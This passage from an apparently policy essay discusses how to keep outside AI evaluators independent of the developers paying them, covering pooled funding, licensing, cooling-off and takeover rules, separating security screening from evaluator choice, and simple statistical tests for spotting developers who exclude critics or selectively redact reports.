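**Pooled funding** has precedents in public supervision. National banks in the United States pay compulsory fees that fund their federal supervisor, but they don't choose their examiners. If five AI developers paid equally into a fund that assigned evaluations, each would supply a fifth of the money, and none could move its share to a more lenient evaluator. The fund has to choose the evaluators as well as pay them, or developers will still pick lenient ones. Contributions should also be compulsory, because a developer could leave a voluntary fund after a bad report.

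Government licensing alone wouldn't solve the payment problem. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, helped draft the part of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act that would create licensed verification organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping" to keep the companies' favour. Licensing could deter this if the government revoked licences for poor work, but a licensed firm would still want its client to hire it again.

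Cooling-off periods can apply when an evaluator's staff move to a rival of the developer, to protect the developer's secrets, and when they move to the developer itself, to protect the evaluator's independence. Sarbanes-Oxley has a rule of the second kind, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. But a rule about individual jobs would not cover the purchase of a whole firm, which is a gap to check for in the cooling-off terms of OpenAI's November protocols. thezvi cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator hoping for such an offer has a reason to be lenient, so the contract should also rule out takeover talks during the assessment and for some time afterwards.

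**Separating the security check from the choice of evaluator** most directly addresses the problem of developers excluding critics. Marlow would choose its own team, and an outside body would screen the members against published criteria. The developer could object to a team member if it had evidence, but Marlow would choose the replacement. If Marlow had passed the screening, the developer couldn't reject it.

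In international nuclear inspection, roughly speaking, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chooses its inspectors, and a state can object to any of them. The agency then proposes someone else, and can take repeated refusals to its board. States can still misuse this right. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, which removed about a third of the agency's most experienced core group for the country. The rules formally allowed this, but the agency's director general condemned it. A right to object to individuals therefore needs a limit on how often a developer can use it.

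This seems the best of the five remedies to adopt first, because a developer would lose little that it needs for security. It could still control the workspace, inspect the laptops and suspend anyone who broke the rules.

### How to tell that a check is being misused

A single refusal rarely shows a bad motive, but a pattern can. Suppose 20 researchers have all passed the same outside security check, and eight of them have publicly criticised the developer. The developer refuses five, all of them critics. If it had picked five people without regard to criticism, the chance of choosing only critics would be

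C(8,5) / C(20,5) = 56 / 15,504 ≈ 0.4%

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. That would be strong grounds for an investigation, though the critics might share some other feature, such as jobs at a rival.

Real numbers will usually be smaller. If three of six researchers are critics and two researchers are refused, the chance that both would be critics if refusals were random is 3 in 15, or 20%, so such a result proves very little. An outside body would have to combine several developers' records or read the reasons for each refusal. Either approach requires developers to record refusals, including cases in which an evaluator withdrew a name after an informal warning.

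Comparing how a developer treats different outsiders can reveal more from a single case. If a developer withholds a document from Transluce as too sensitive but shows it to a consultant or an investor under weaker confidentiality terms, security is unlikely to be the real reason. The same is true if the developer cuts a figure from a critical report and later uses that figure in its own marketing.

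A neutral reader could check redactions by comparing the full and published versions of several reports. The reader would count the cuts that fell outside the agreed categories and see whether the developer removed similar details more often from unfavourable findings than from favourable ones. OpenAI's board committee will already receive Transluce's complete report, so it could make this comparison and publish the counts without revealing the redacted details.

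An evaluator that loses access a week after sending a critical draft has reason to suspect retaliation, but the developer may have found a real breach that week. The session logs should show whether it did, so the evaluator should be able to have an outsider examine them, and the contract should require the developer to keep them after it closes the account.
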